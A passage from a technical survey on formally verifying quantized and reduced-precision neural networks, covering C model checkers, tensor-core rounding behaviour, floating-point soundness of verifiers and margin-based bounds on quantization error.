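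Most of these clips should be removable before the solver starts. If the weights were spread evenly between −127 and 127, about a quarter of the pairs would fail the more precise test, leaving roughly 9,600 clips. Trained weights tend to cluster around 0, so fewer would remain.

Limits on the permitted inputs make more clips unnecessary. Suppose the layer receives the pixels of a digit image as integers from 0 to 255, and each can change by up to 4. Two black background pixels then contribute at most 4 × 127 × 2 = 1,016, so that pair needs no clip, whatever its weights. A pair with one background pixel can saturate only if its weights are close to their limits.

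Interval bounds also remain easy to compute. Raising an input never lowers a pair's saturated sum if its weight is positive, and never raises the sum if its weight is negative. To find a neuron's largest possible accumulator value, a verifier can therefore set each input with a positive weight to its upper limit and each input with a negative weight to its lower limit, then run the kernel's arithmetic once. Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the smallest value.

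## Verifying the C code of a quantized network

For all the encodings described so far, someone has to write each layer's constraints by hand. If that person overlooks a rounding step or a 16-bit saturation, the solver analyses the wrong function. Software model checkers instead translate C source code into logic automatically and search for an input that violates a stated condition. This removes manual encoding as a source of error, but the proof covers only the C code given to the checker. So far, researchers have mostly checked code generated for the purpose, not PyTorch's or LiteRT's own kernels.

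### From source code to a solver query

This C program computes one neuron with two inputs:

```c
int w[2] = {2, -3};
int x[2] = {nondet_int(), nondet_int()};
assume(x[0] >= 0 && x[0] <= 10 && x[1] >= 0 && x[1] <= 10);
int a = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
    a = a + w[i] * x[i];
int y = a < 0 ? 0 : a;
assert(y <= 20);
```

The function nondet_int stands for an arbitrary integer. The assume line restricts the inputs, much as the radius does in a robustness query, and the assert line states the property. A bounded model checker then works as follows:

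1. It unrolls the loop, which means replacing it with one copy of its body for each pass.
2. It gives every new value of a variable its own name. The loop becomes a₁ = 2x₀ and a₂ = a₁ − 3x₁, and the ReLU becomes "y is 0 if a₂ < 0, and a₂ otherwise".
3. It represents each variable as a bit vector as wide as its C type, usually 32 bits for an int.
4. It combines these equations with the assumed limits and the negation of the assertion, y > 20.
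5. It passes the result to an SMT solver.

The solver finds no solution here because a₂ is at most 20, so the assertion always holds. If the assertion were y ≤ 19, the solver would return x₀ = 10 and x₁ = 0 as a counterexample.

Unrolling is a serious limitation for programs in general, since the checker covers only the loop iterations it has unrolled. A feedforward network avoids this problem because its layer sizes fix how many times each loop runs.

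### Fixed-point networks in ESBMC

Much of the work on quantized networks uses ESBMC, an open-source model checker for C. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) added fixed-point arithmetic to it and replaced Nvidia's CUDA libraries with an abstract model that approximates their behaviour. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song et al., 2021) restricted the method to single-threaded C and extended it to smooth activation functions.

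This method first converts a trained network to C, then replaces each arithmetic operation with a function such as fxp_add or fxp_mult. These functions reproduce arithmetic with a chosen number of bits before and after the binary point.

Their introductory example is a network that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂)

and must never return less than 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498), real arithmetic gives 2.745. With six fractional bits, Sena and colleagues report 2.6867, which violates the property. Truncating the inputs to 47/64 and 31/64 gives almost the same figure, 172/64 = 2.6875. But rounding them to the nearest values, 48/64 and 32/64, gives 2.75, which satisfies it. The verdict therefore depends on how the conversion function rounds, as well as on the number of bits.

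The generated code also differs from a framework kernel in when it reduces precision. Its fxp_mult function returns each product at the network's precision, so a neuron with 25 inputs can accumulate 25 separate errors. A framework kernel normally keeps the products exact in a wide accumulator and converts only their sum.

Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) packaged the method as the tool *QNNVerifier*, which accepts networks in formats including ONNX, Keras and TensorFlow. It requires the same fixed-point precision throughout the network, so it has no zero points or per-layer scales, and its model is further from LiteRT's arithmetic than QVIP's is. This restriction comes from the tool, since C can express arbitrary multipliers and saturating pairs of products.

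To speed up the solver, both papers compute interval bounds for each neuron with Frama-C, a program that analyses C code, and insert these bounds into the code as further assume lines. This made some of Sena and colleagues' checks up to a hundred times faster, but only where the property was true.

These lines are safe only if the bounds are correct, because the model checker silently ignores any execution that violates an assumption. In the workflow Song and colleagues describe, Frama-C computes the bounds before the tool substitutes fixed-point operations and lookup tables. A rounding error could then push a neuron's value just outside its interval, and the checker would ignore that execution even if it led to a counterexample. Computing the bounds after the substitution, as Sena and colleagues describe, avoids this problem.

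### Lookup tables for activation functions

ReLU needs only an if-statement, but the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and the hyperbolic tangent involve exponentials, which SMT solvers handle poorly. Sena and colleagues replace them with tables of precomputed values. If a function's slope never exceeds λ, a table with N evenly spaced entries over an interval of length L has an error of at most λL/(N − 1). To keep the error below ε, the table therefore needs

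N ≥ 1 + λL/ε

The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so covering the range from −20 to 20 with an error of at most 0.01 takes 1 + 0.25 × 40 / 0.01 = 1,001 entries.

The experiments used tables from −6 to 6, with steps of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. The two test networks were very small. One had layers of 4, 7 and 3 neurons, including the inputs, and classified iris flowers. The other had layers of 25, 10, 4 and 5 and recognized vowels in 5-by-5-pixel images. Each network had 8-, 16- and 32-bit versions, which made 156 checks in total.

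| Table step | Safe | Counterexample | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 | 63 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 62 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 90 | 0 | 66 |

The result of one vowel check changed from a counterexample to "safe" when the step fell from 0.1 to 0.01. With the finest table, the checker ran out of memory on every check that had previously produced a counterexample. Sena and colleagues chose the middle setting and confirmed its counterexamples by running them on a MATLAB version of the networks that doesn't use the tables. That test can expose a false counterexample but not a false "safe" result, and they acknowledge that the tables could cause either error.

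This approximation is unnecessary for 8-bit numbers because an input has only 256 possible values. A table with 256 entries can reproduce the activation function exactly, provided it contains the outputs the device computes.

### Results at different bit widths

Sena and colleagues tested the iris network at every width from 6 to 32 bits. For one property of the species *Iris versicolor*, the verdict was "safe" at 6 bits, a counterexample at 7, "safe" at 8, a counterexample from 9 to 11, and "safe" from 12 upwards. Giacobbe and colleagues found the same irregularity. Sena and colleagues report that verdicts for this network settle at 12 bits, but their detailed results contain one exception, a property with a counterexample at every width from 8 to 31 and a "safe" verdict at 32.

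The 6-bit results need particular caution. All six bits come before the binary point, so inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 can only become 0 or 1. Every property was "safe" at this width, but a network that distinguishes so few inputs is unlikely to be a useful classifier.

The largest test used 45 networks from the ACAS Xu aircraft system, each with several hundred neurons. ESBMC proved one property for all 45, while Marabou, which analyses the real-valued model, timed out on 13. Neurify, another real-valued verifier, also proved the property for all 45. When both tools used one thread, ESBMC was faster than Neurify on 24 networks.

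The comparison makes the quantized method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose this property because it caused the fewest timeouts for the other tools. They also used 32-bit numbers with 28 bits before the binary point to prevent overflow, which left four for fractions. The resulting steps of 1/16 are as coarse as those in Giacobbe and colleagues' 8-bit network, so the function that ESBMC verified may differ considerably from the real-valued one.

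ESBMC's preprocessing rearranges long sums into trees, as Giacobbe and colleagues did by hand, and simplifies expressions. Without the simplification, no check on the two small networks finished within 128 gigabytes of memory. Yices2 was the fastest of the four SMT solvers, although it had timed out on Giacobbe and colleagues' much larger formulas.

### Eight verifiers on 912 programs

A proof by a model checker is only as reliable as the model checker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with assertions, 450 of them safe and 462 unsafe. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They use 32-bit floating point, not integers, so the results are only indirect evidence about quantized networks.

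The researchers determined the right answer for most programs without using a verifier. They tested some functions on every possible 32-bit input and built other networks whose design determined the answer. They also translated networks from VNN-COMP, the competition for real-valued verifiers, and replayed the known counterexamples on the C code. They removed two of the 208 unsafe cases because their counterexamples no longer worked. They could not test the competition's "safe" verdicts this way and had to trust them, so 125 labels are less certain than the rest.

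Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so more than a fifth of the definite verdicts were wrong. Most of the errors were false alarms, but in all ten of its errors PeSCo reported an unsafe program as safe.

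Size was a major obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the single-layer programs but fewer than 10% of the programs in any category of complete networks. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 reinforcement-learning programs, whose networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons.

The math library caused further errors. The C standard does not fix the exact result of functions such as expf, so a verifier has to assume a result or use a particular implementation. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of the MUSL library, CBMC's definite verdicts on the 180 affected programs fell from 169 to 57. Nearly all its incorrect verdicts disappeared, while the number of correct ones barely changed.

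ESBMC's lack of incorrect verdicts in the table is also recent. Before the first version of the benchmark appeared, ESBMC gave 295 incorrect verdicts on these programs. The researchers, who help develop ESBMC, traced the problem to a faulty implementation of k-induction, a technique for proving properties of loops. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but gave ten incorrect verdicts, while its 2026 version gave none but solved only 114.

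A quantized network that uses only integers and ReLU needs no floating-point arithmetic or math library functions, so these tools may do better on it. A similar benchmark of integer programs would measure any improvement.

### Exporting PyTorch's integer weights

Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, came closer to a framework by taking the weights for their C program from a network that PyTorch had quantized. Theirs is a graph neural network, which classifies the vertices of a graph. Each layer computes

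xC + yA + zR + b

for every vertex, where x holds the vertex's own features, y the sum of its neighbours' features, and z the sum over the whole graph. C, A and R are weight matrices.

The researchers used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, and only part of its arithmetic survives the export.

| Part of the network | In PyTorch | In the C program |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8-bit integers | The same integers, in a transposed matrix |
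| Inputs to a layer | Floating point, quantized at run time | Integers for the graph's features |
| Bias | Floating point | round(b / s_w), where s_w is the weight scale |
| Batch normalization | Floating-point layer | Multiplication and addition with precomputed constants |

The researchers had to decide during the work whether to quantize the bias, and they chose the rule themselves. It is reasonable for the first layer, where integer inputs have a scale of 1, so the accumulator's scale equals the weight scale. With a weight scale of 0.01, a bias of 0.034 becomes 3, which represents 0.03, whereas PyTorch would keep 0.034. The constant added in batch normalization needs the same conversion, or the program will add numbers on two different scales.

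The treatment of inputs can cause larger differences. Suppose the neighbour sums in a graph range from 0 to 50 and PyTorch maps them to 256 integers. The scale is then 50/255, or about 0.196, and a sum of 1 becomes 5, which represents 0.98. A program that uses the integer sum directly computes with exactly 1. PyTorch's scale also depends on the largest sum in the graph, so an exact verifier would have to treat the scale as another unknown.

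Chernobrovkin and colleagues present their program as a proof of concept. For a network with one layer and two hidden values per vertex, ESBMC took 17 seconds on a graph with one vertex and an hour and a half on a graph with two. But they trained their networks on graphs with 40 to 50 vertices and used 32 hidden values for most accuracy measurements. The C program shows how to transfer PyTorch's weights to a model checker, but the method is far from verifying a useful graph network.

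### The compiler and the kernel

Checking C code is most convincing when engineers compile and deploy the same file that was checked. This is realistic for microcontrollers, because onnx2c and keras2c, which Manino and colleagues used to generate their benchmark, produce self-contained C for such devices. A proof about that file covers the order of operations, the rounding and the clipping, so nobody has to describe them separately.

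The output of the C code can still depend on the compiler. The result of shifting a negative integer to the right varies between compilers, so −27 shifted by one place could become −14 or −13. C also does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows, although a model checker can test for overflow. If the code avoids both, any correct compiler gives the same integer results. Floating-point code is less predictable because compilers and libraries may change the order of additions.

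The gap is wider for PyTorch and the optimized LiteRT kernels because they get much of their speed from vector instructions, such as Intel's VPMADDUBSW, that ordinary C operators do not express. A verifier would need a model of each instruction, as the 2020 study needed a model of CUDA, and a mistake in any of these models could again produce a false "safe" verdict.

LiteRT's reference kernels are a more practical target because they avoid such instructions. A model checker would be useful even if it handled only the function that requantizes an accumulator, which is a few lines long. The checker could compare this function with a verifier's rounding constraints for every 32-bit accumulator value, with the multiplier fixed. This would confirm that the constraints match the source code, and a faster integer-programming tool could then verify the network.

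## Networks that run in reduced-precision floating point

Model checkers can analyse floating-point C programs because the source code fixes the order of the operations. On graphics processors (GPUs), where most large networks run, the order depends on the software library, the chip and sometimes the number of requests the server processes together. Many of these networks are quantized to floating-point numbers with fewer bits rather than entirely to integers. An exact model of such a network has to include the order of every addition, and that order isn't fixed in some kernels.

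### Formats and schemes

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that places the binary point. Its steps therefore grow with the size of the number, unlike those of an 8-bit integer with a single scale. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, list the formats available on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, including these:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Step just above 1 | Largest value |
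|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (single precision) | 24 | 0.00000012 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 11 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit E4M3 | 4 | 0.125 | 448 |
| 8-bit E5M2 | 3 | 0.25 | 57,344 |
| 4-bit E2M1 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested language models in bfloat16, 8-bit floating point, and 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats. The format determines what an exact model must contain.

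An exact model of a bfloat16 network has to include the order of the additions, the precision of the running total, and every point at which the software rounds a result back to 16 bits. For eight-bit floating point, it also has to include scales. *Sable* (2026) describes a deployed scheme that uses E4M3 with one scale per array and quantizes activations as the network runs, so the activation scale is another unknown for the verifier, as it is with PyTorch's dynamic quantization.

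Weight-only schemes store each weight as a 4-bit integer and expand it to a floating-point number before multiplying. This expansion can also round. Suppose a weight is 7 and its scale is 0.1. In bfloat16 the scale becomes 205/2048, or about 0.1001, and multiplying it by 7 gives about 0.7007, which rounds to about 0.6992. A kernel that multiplied the activations by 7 and applied the scale to their sum would skip this rounding, so the model has to specify when the kernel applies the scale.

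The verifier also needs the actual weight file, because the same quantization software can produce different weights on different machines. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) compares files from llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the default builds for x86 and ARM processors wrote different bytes in three of the four formats tested. The files matched once the researchers stopped the compiler from merging a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

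### When the order of addition changes the result

In single precision, the number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 2²⁴ + 2. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between them, and the usual rule rounds it to 2²⁴. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Double precision has enough bits to give 1 in both cases. With bfloat16's eight significant bits, the problem starts at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256.

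Floating-point addition is not associative, so the formula for a layer does not define a single floating-point function. A sum of 784 products can be computed in an enormous number of orders, and software chooses among them for speed.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ignoring rounding can make a verifier's proofs false. For a network that others had trained, they found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims.

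Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which requires a verifier to correctly bound the output of the real-valued network, from practical soundness, which requires it to bound every output that the deployed network can produce in its environment. The environment includes the precision, the rounding rule, the hardware and the order of operations. If the order can vary from run to run, one input has a set of possible outputs, and a "safe" verdict has to cover all of them. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not make it practically sound, because it would still be analysing the real-valued network.

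They prove their main results for the simplest possible case, a sum of constants. A verifier that uses interval bounds adds the numbers in some order and, whenever a result is not representable, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The resulting interval always contains the exact sum, but it may not contain every floating-point sum. For the three numbers above:

- In the order 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the first addition gives the interval from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2, and the final interval runs from 0 to 2. It contains both possible results.
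- In the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, nothing needs rounding, and the interval contains only 1. A device that adds in the first order returns 0.

If the environment always adds numbers in one known order, following that order makes the bounds practically sound. If it allows every order, Szász and colleagues prove that there is always some choice of order and inputs for which the interval misses a possible result. A verifier could instead compute the lower limit using the order that gives the smallest sum, but they show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest or by absolute value does not always find that order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. More refined methods that track how neurons depend on one another have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they give the same intervals or slightly wider ones.

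Researchers tested eight verifiers on digit classifiers designed to give different answers in different computing environments. One classifier labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. A verifier passed a test if it certified none of the first 100 images.

| Verifiers | Different precision | Different order, easy | Different order, harder | Different order, hardest |
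|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the passes in the "harder" column to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wide enough. The last column is weaker evidence of a practical problem, since that classifier behaved normally in all eight environments they tried. They count it as a failure because some order changes its answers and a verifier cannot easily rule that order out. The experiment shows that someone who controls the weights can defeat these tools, but it does not measure how often ordinary networks receive false certificates.

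### A certificate that allows for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a fast certification method on ordinary networks. The method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the network's scores can change. If the winning label leads another by a margin m, and no input within distance ε can reduce that margin by more than L·ε, the other label cannot overtake it when m > L·ε. L is usually an overestimate, so it might leave enough room for rounding errors.

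Murray found counterexamples to certificates from a program that other researchers had formally verified for real arithmetic. For three normally trained 32-bit image classifiers, he found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test image. When he altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, the search found false certificates for 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion-MNIST images and 370 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

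A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead subtracts two separate error bounds:

m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m is the margin the floating-point network computes. E₁ bounds the rounding error in that margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within the radius. If m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the real-arithmetic check passes with 0.5 to spare, so the new check passes if E₁ + E₂ is below 0.5.

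Murray bounds the errors using a standard result about sums of n products. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, the total error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, regardless of the order of addition. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, this allows an error of about 6 around the exact answer of 1, a wide range that contains both 0 and 1. The method carries these error bounds from layer to layer and checks that no number can overflow. An optional step tightens the bounds by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference.

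The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each method certified, whether or not the network labelled them correctly. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions.

| Network | Real arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With the 64-bit measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
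| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop, and the HIGGS test covered 500,000 inputs. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs are much larger relative to the permitted change, so their rounding errors use up more of the margin. The network's size is not the cause, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost little.

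These results are for 32-bit (single-precision) networks. With 16-bit half precision, the method certified nothing. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the error factor is about 0.005% in single precision but 47% in half precision. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the half-precision bound is so loose that the program does not run. ERAN, an existing verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding, certified nothing in half precision either.

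The theory also assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest value, as the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic normally requires. The units that do most of the multiplication on current Nvidia GPUs don't follow this rule. Murray leaves hardware-specific kernels and reduced-precision accelerators to future work. He verified the theory in a proof assistant, but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

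### What a tensor core computes

A tensor core is the part of an Nvidia GPU that multiplies small matrices. It adds several products to a running total in one step:

1. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the total.
2. It shifts the other numbers to line up with that exponent and discards any digits that fall off the end.
3. It adds the shifted numbers as integers.
4. It converts the sum to the output format. For 32-bit outputs, it discards the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

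Khattak and Mikaitis worked out, for 11 GPUs, how many products each tensor core adds in one step and how many binary places it keeps, measured from the largest exponent. The table lists their results.

| GPU | 16-bit inputs: products | 16-bit inputs: places | 8-bit inputs: products | 8-bit inputs: places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | not supported | not supported |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | not supported | not supported |
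| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

Suppose one of 32 products is 1 and the other 31 are each 2⁻¹⁴. The exact sum is about 1.0019. The H100's 8-bit tensor core keeps only 13 binary places, so it discards the 31 small products and returns 1. The B200 returns the exact sum. An H100 can too if the kernel uses an instruction that first converts the inputs to 16 bits, so the result depends on the instruction as well as the GPU.

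An exact verifier may have to track the factors of each product as well as its value. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two products, each equal to 2⁻²³, to a product of 2.25. The small products counted towards the total when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but disappeared when it came from 1 × 2.25. This happens because the hardware calculates a product's exponent from the exponents of its factors and does not adjust it before aligning the products for addition.

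The researchers found this behaviour by comparing a software model with the hardware on random inputs and correcting the model after each mismatch. In one test with 16-bit inputs, an earlier model of the V100 gave different results from the hardware on 55.4% of inputs, while the corrected model always matched it. The final models matched the hardware in every test, typically on ten million random inputs for each range of values.

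This is strong evidence but not a proof, because a calculation with 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. In one of the published tests, two incomplete models also matched the hardware every time, because the test never triggered the behaviour they lacked. The models cover single tensor-core instructions and don't include the newer 4-bit and 6-bit floating-point formats.

### From one instruction to a language model

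Cankaya extended these tensor-core models to a complete language model. His program runs on a CPU and predicts every bit that Qwen3-4B computes in bfloat16 on several Nvidia GPUs. In a test of one of the model's attention blocks with a 4,000-token input, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values. He also checked a full pass through the model's 36 layers.

The program has to imitate much more than multiplication. Nvidia's hardware approximates exponentials, for instance, so Cankaya recorded its output for every 32-bit input in a four-gigabyte table. He lists what anyone needs to know to reproduce a result:

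- the GPU model
- the exact quantized weights
- how the operator divided the work among GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests in each batch

Batch size can affect the output because the library may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests together. A robustness proof for a batch of one might therefore not hold when the same request is batched with others. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests made no difference.

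Some 4-bit kernels are not deterministic even when all this information is fixed. In a version of Qwen3-8B quantized with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, one kernel let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, so repeated runs gave different results. Another kernel for the same model always gave the same result. An exact model of the first kernel would have to allow every order in which the threads could finish.

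Cankaya's program repeats individual runs so that inspectors can check what an AI company's computers have been doing. Proving robustness would require reasoning about all permitted inputs at once.

### Comparing compiled kernels

A verifier could analyse one kernel and then show that another gives identical results. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for the second step. It reads the assembly code of two kernels and reconstructs, for each output, a tree showing which numbers the kernel adds and in what order. The tool classifies the kernels as equivalent if their trees match. Trees still match if the two sides of an addition are swapped, but not if the additions are grouped differently.

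The researchers tested the tool on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels. Whenever it declared two versions equivalent, they produced the same bytes on every test input, which is consistent with the tool being sound. But it is incomplete and often failed to recognize equivalent versions. It sorted the tested versions of an attention kernel into 2,655 groups, although their outputs fell into only 266.

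It also stops at the assembly code. Nvidia's software translates that code into machine instructions and could still change the order of additions. It also assumes that a tensor core adds its products exactly and then rounds once, whereas Khattak and Mikaitis found that it discards digits first. This difference should not affect a comparison of two kernels that give the same products to the same instructions, but it would matter for a verifier that used the trees to calculate outputs.

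Yang and colleagues also reconstructed the arithmetic of cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source matrix library. On one GPU, their version matched it bit for bit for 110,753 of 110,813 randomly chosen matrix sizes. The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS, which left out the last few products of some very long sums. In one example, it added 8,640 products instead of 8,648. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication never calls the faulty routine, but a verifier that used the mathematical formula would be wrong about any program that does.

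### Arithmetic that computes only the digits it needs

Another approach is to change the device so that its results match the real-valued model. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap on Embedded Systems* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes calculating the most significant digits first and continuing only until the answer is certain. For a ReLU, for example, the sign of the sum is often enough to determine that the output is 0.

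The software evaluation covered a set of image classifiers, with detailed figures for one, using 8-bit floating-point numbers as the building blocks. Of that network's 8.92 million comparisons, 92.3% needed only one block. Comparisons in convolutions with ReLU never needed more than two blocks, but those in max-pooling, which selects the largest of several values, needed up to 1,151. Most of the extreme cases were exact ties, where no leading digits can show which value is larger.

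If the method works at scale, a proof about the real-valued network would apply directly to the device. But the software version has significant overhead, and the special hardware meant to remove it is unfinished. The paper is a three-page work-in-progress report and does not include a verified network.

### Why integer sums are easier

Exact integer sums don't depend on the order of the additions, so the batch size, the number of threads and the order in which the threads finish don't affect them. Yang and colleagues mention a method that uses this property by splitting high-precision numbers into 8-bit integers, which the GPU can multiply and add exactly.

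The difference is just as large for a solver. One linear equation encodes an exact integer accumulator, however many inputs the neuron has. On a B200, a neuron with 4,096 16-bit floating-point inputs takes at least 256 tensor-core steps. Each step needs constraints to find the largest exponent, shift the other numbers by an amount that depends on it, and discard digits. An integer accumulator needs rounding and clipping only once, at the end, which is much simpler to encode.

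An "8-bit integer" language model may still contain floating-point steps. *Sable* describes SmoothQuant, a deployed scheme with 8-bit integer weights and activations and a separate activation scale for each token. SmoothQuant's matrix products can use exact integer sums, but an exact model must also cover the scale calculations and any floating-point arithmetic the software uses between the products.

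*Sable* replaces the model with a more predictable function that uses 8-bit activations and a lookup table for exponentials. It then produces a cryptographic proof that someone evaluated this function correctly on a given input. For Qwen2.5-32B, this function loses more next-token accuracy than either of the two deployed 8-bit schemes. More precise numbers would help, but the proof would require more computation. With 12-bit numbers in part of the attention calculation, for example, some values would be far too large for the lookup table.

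*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) studies the same trade-off on nine language models, with activation scales fixed in advance. Like *Sable*, it is about proofs that a particular run followed the stated arithmetic. Such a proof does not show that the model would give an acceptable answer to a slightly different input.

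## Approximate methods: bounding the effect of quantization

Exact verifiers follow every rounding step, and most of those described so far run out of time as the network or the radius grows. Approximate methods are faster because they track ranges of values instead of individual ones. They may fail to prove a true property, but some are still sound for the deployed network, depending on what they approximate.

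### Three meanings of "approximate"

Some methods over-approximate the quantized network's own arithmetic. For each neuron, they compute a range that contains every integer it can produce, and usually some that it cannot. Interval bounds and EQV's bounding stage both do this. If a method's rounding and clipping rules match the kernel's, its proofs hold for the deployed network.

Other methods bound how far the quantized network's outputs can be from the real-valued model's. Combined with a proof about the real-valued model, such a bound can show that quantization changes no label in the input region. The bound alone does not determine which label the quantized network assigns.

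Engineers can also analyse a simpler scheme, such as the real-valued model or a version with power-of-two scales, and apply the verdict to the deployed network. Even if the analysis is exact, its verdict is not guaranteed to hold for that network. Alsmann and colleagues call full-precision arithmetic unrealistic for actual computers and warn that ignoring this has severe consequences. A simpler scheme becomes useful once someone bounds how far it can differ from the deployed network.

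### The margin argument

Let fᵢ(x) be the real-valued network's score for label i on input x, and gᵢ(x) the quantized network's score in the same units. Suppose that for every label i and every input x in the region,

|gᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ d

Let a be the right label and b any other. Quantization can lower the score of a by at most d and raise the score of b by at most d, so

g_a(x) − g_b(x) ≥ (f_a(x) − d) − (f_b(x) + d) = f_a(x) − f_b(x) − 2d

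If label a leads every other label by more than 2d throughout the region in the real-valued network, the right-hand side is positive, so the quantized network also assigns label a to every input in the region. A verifier for real-valued networks therefore has to prove a lead of more than 2d instead of more than 0, which is still a linear condition on the outputs.

Suppose the right label leads by at least 1.5 everywhere and quantization changes each score by at most d = 0.6. The required lead is 2d = 1.2, so the argument succeeds. In the worst case, scores of 5.0 and 3.5 become 4.4 and 4.1, and the label stays the same.

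If d is 0.9, the required lead is 1.8, so the argument fails for a lead of 1.5. Quantization could change scores of 5.0 and 3.5 to 4.1 and 4.4, reversing their order, or it could raise both by 0.9 and leave the lead unchanged. The result is inconclusive, and settling it requires a tighter bound or an exact method.

The required lead is smaller if the error range is not symmetric around zero. Suppose every score changes by between −0.2 and 0.5. Then d is 0.5, and the formula gives a required lead of more than 1.0. But the right label's score can fall by at most 0.2 while another's rises by at most 0.5, so a lead of more than 0.7 is enough. When all labels share the same error range, the lead only has to exceed the width of that range.

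The argument requires a bound on every label's score, because a bound on only the correct label's score would still allow another label's score to rise by any amount.

Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, had already noted that a bound on the change in a network's output does not show whether the label changes. They used an SMT solver to find how far from the decision boundary an input must be to keep its label when the parameters change slightly. One of their networks had three hidden neurons and predicted an athlete's sex from height and weight. If every parameter could change by up to 0.01, inputs whose outputs were more than 0.165 from the boundary kept their label. The method covers rounded parameters but not rounded activations.

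### QEBVerif: following the difference through the layers

The simplest way to bound the quantization error is to bound the outputs of the original and quantized networks separately and subtract the ranges. This gives loose bounds because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. If each output can vary from 0 to 10, subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 10 in either direction, even if the outputs never differ by more than 0.1.

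Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, instead carry the difference itself from layer to layer, which they call differential reachability analysis. Suppose a real-valued neuron has inputs x and weights w. Its quantized counterpart has weights v and inputs x + δ, where δ is the error so far. The difference between their sums is

v·(x + δ) − w·x = v·δ + (v − w)·x

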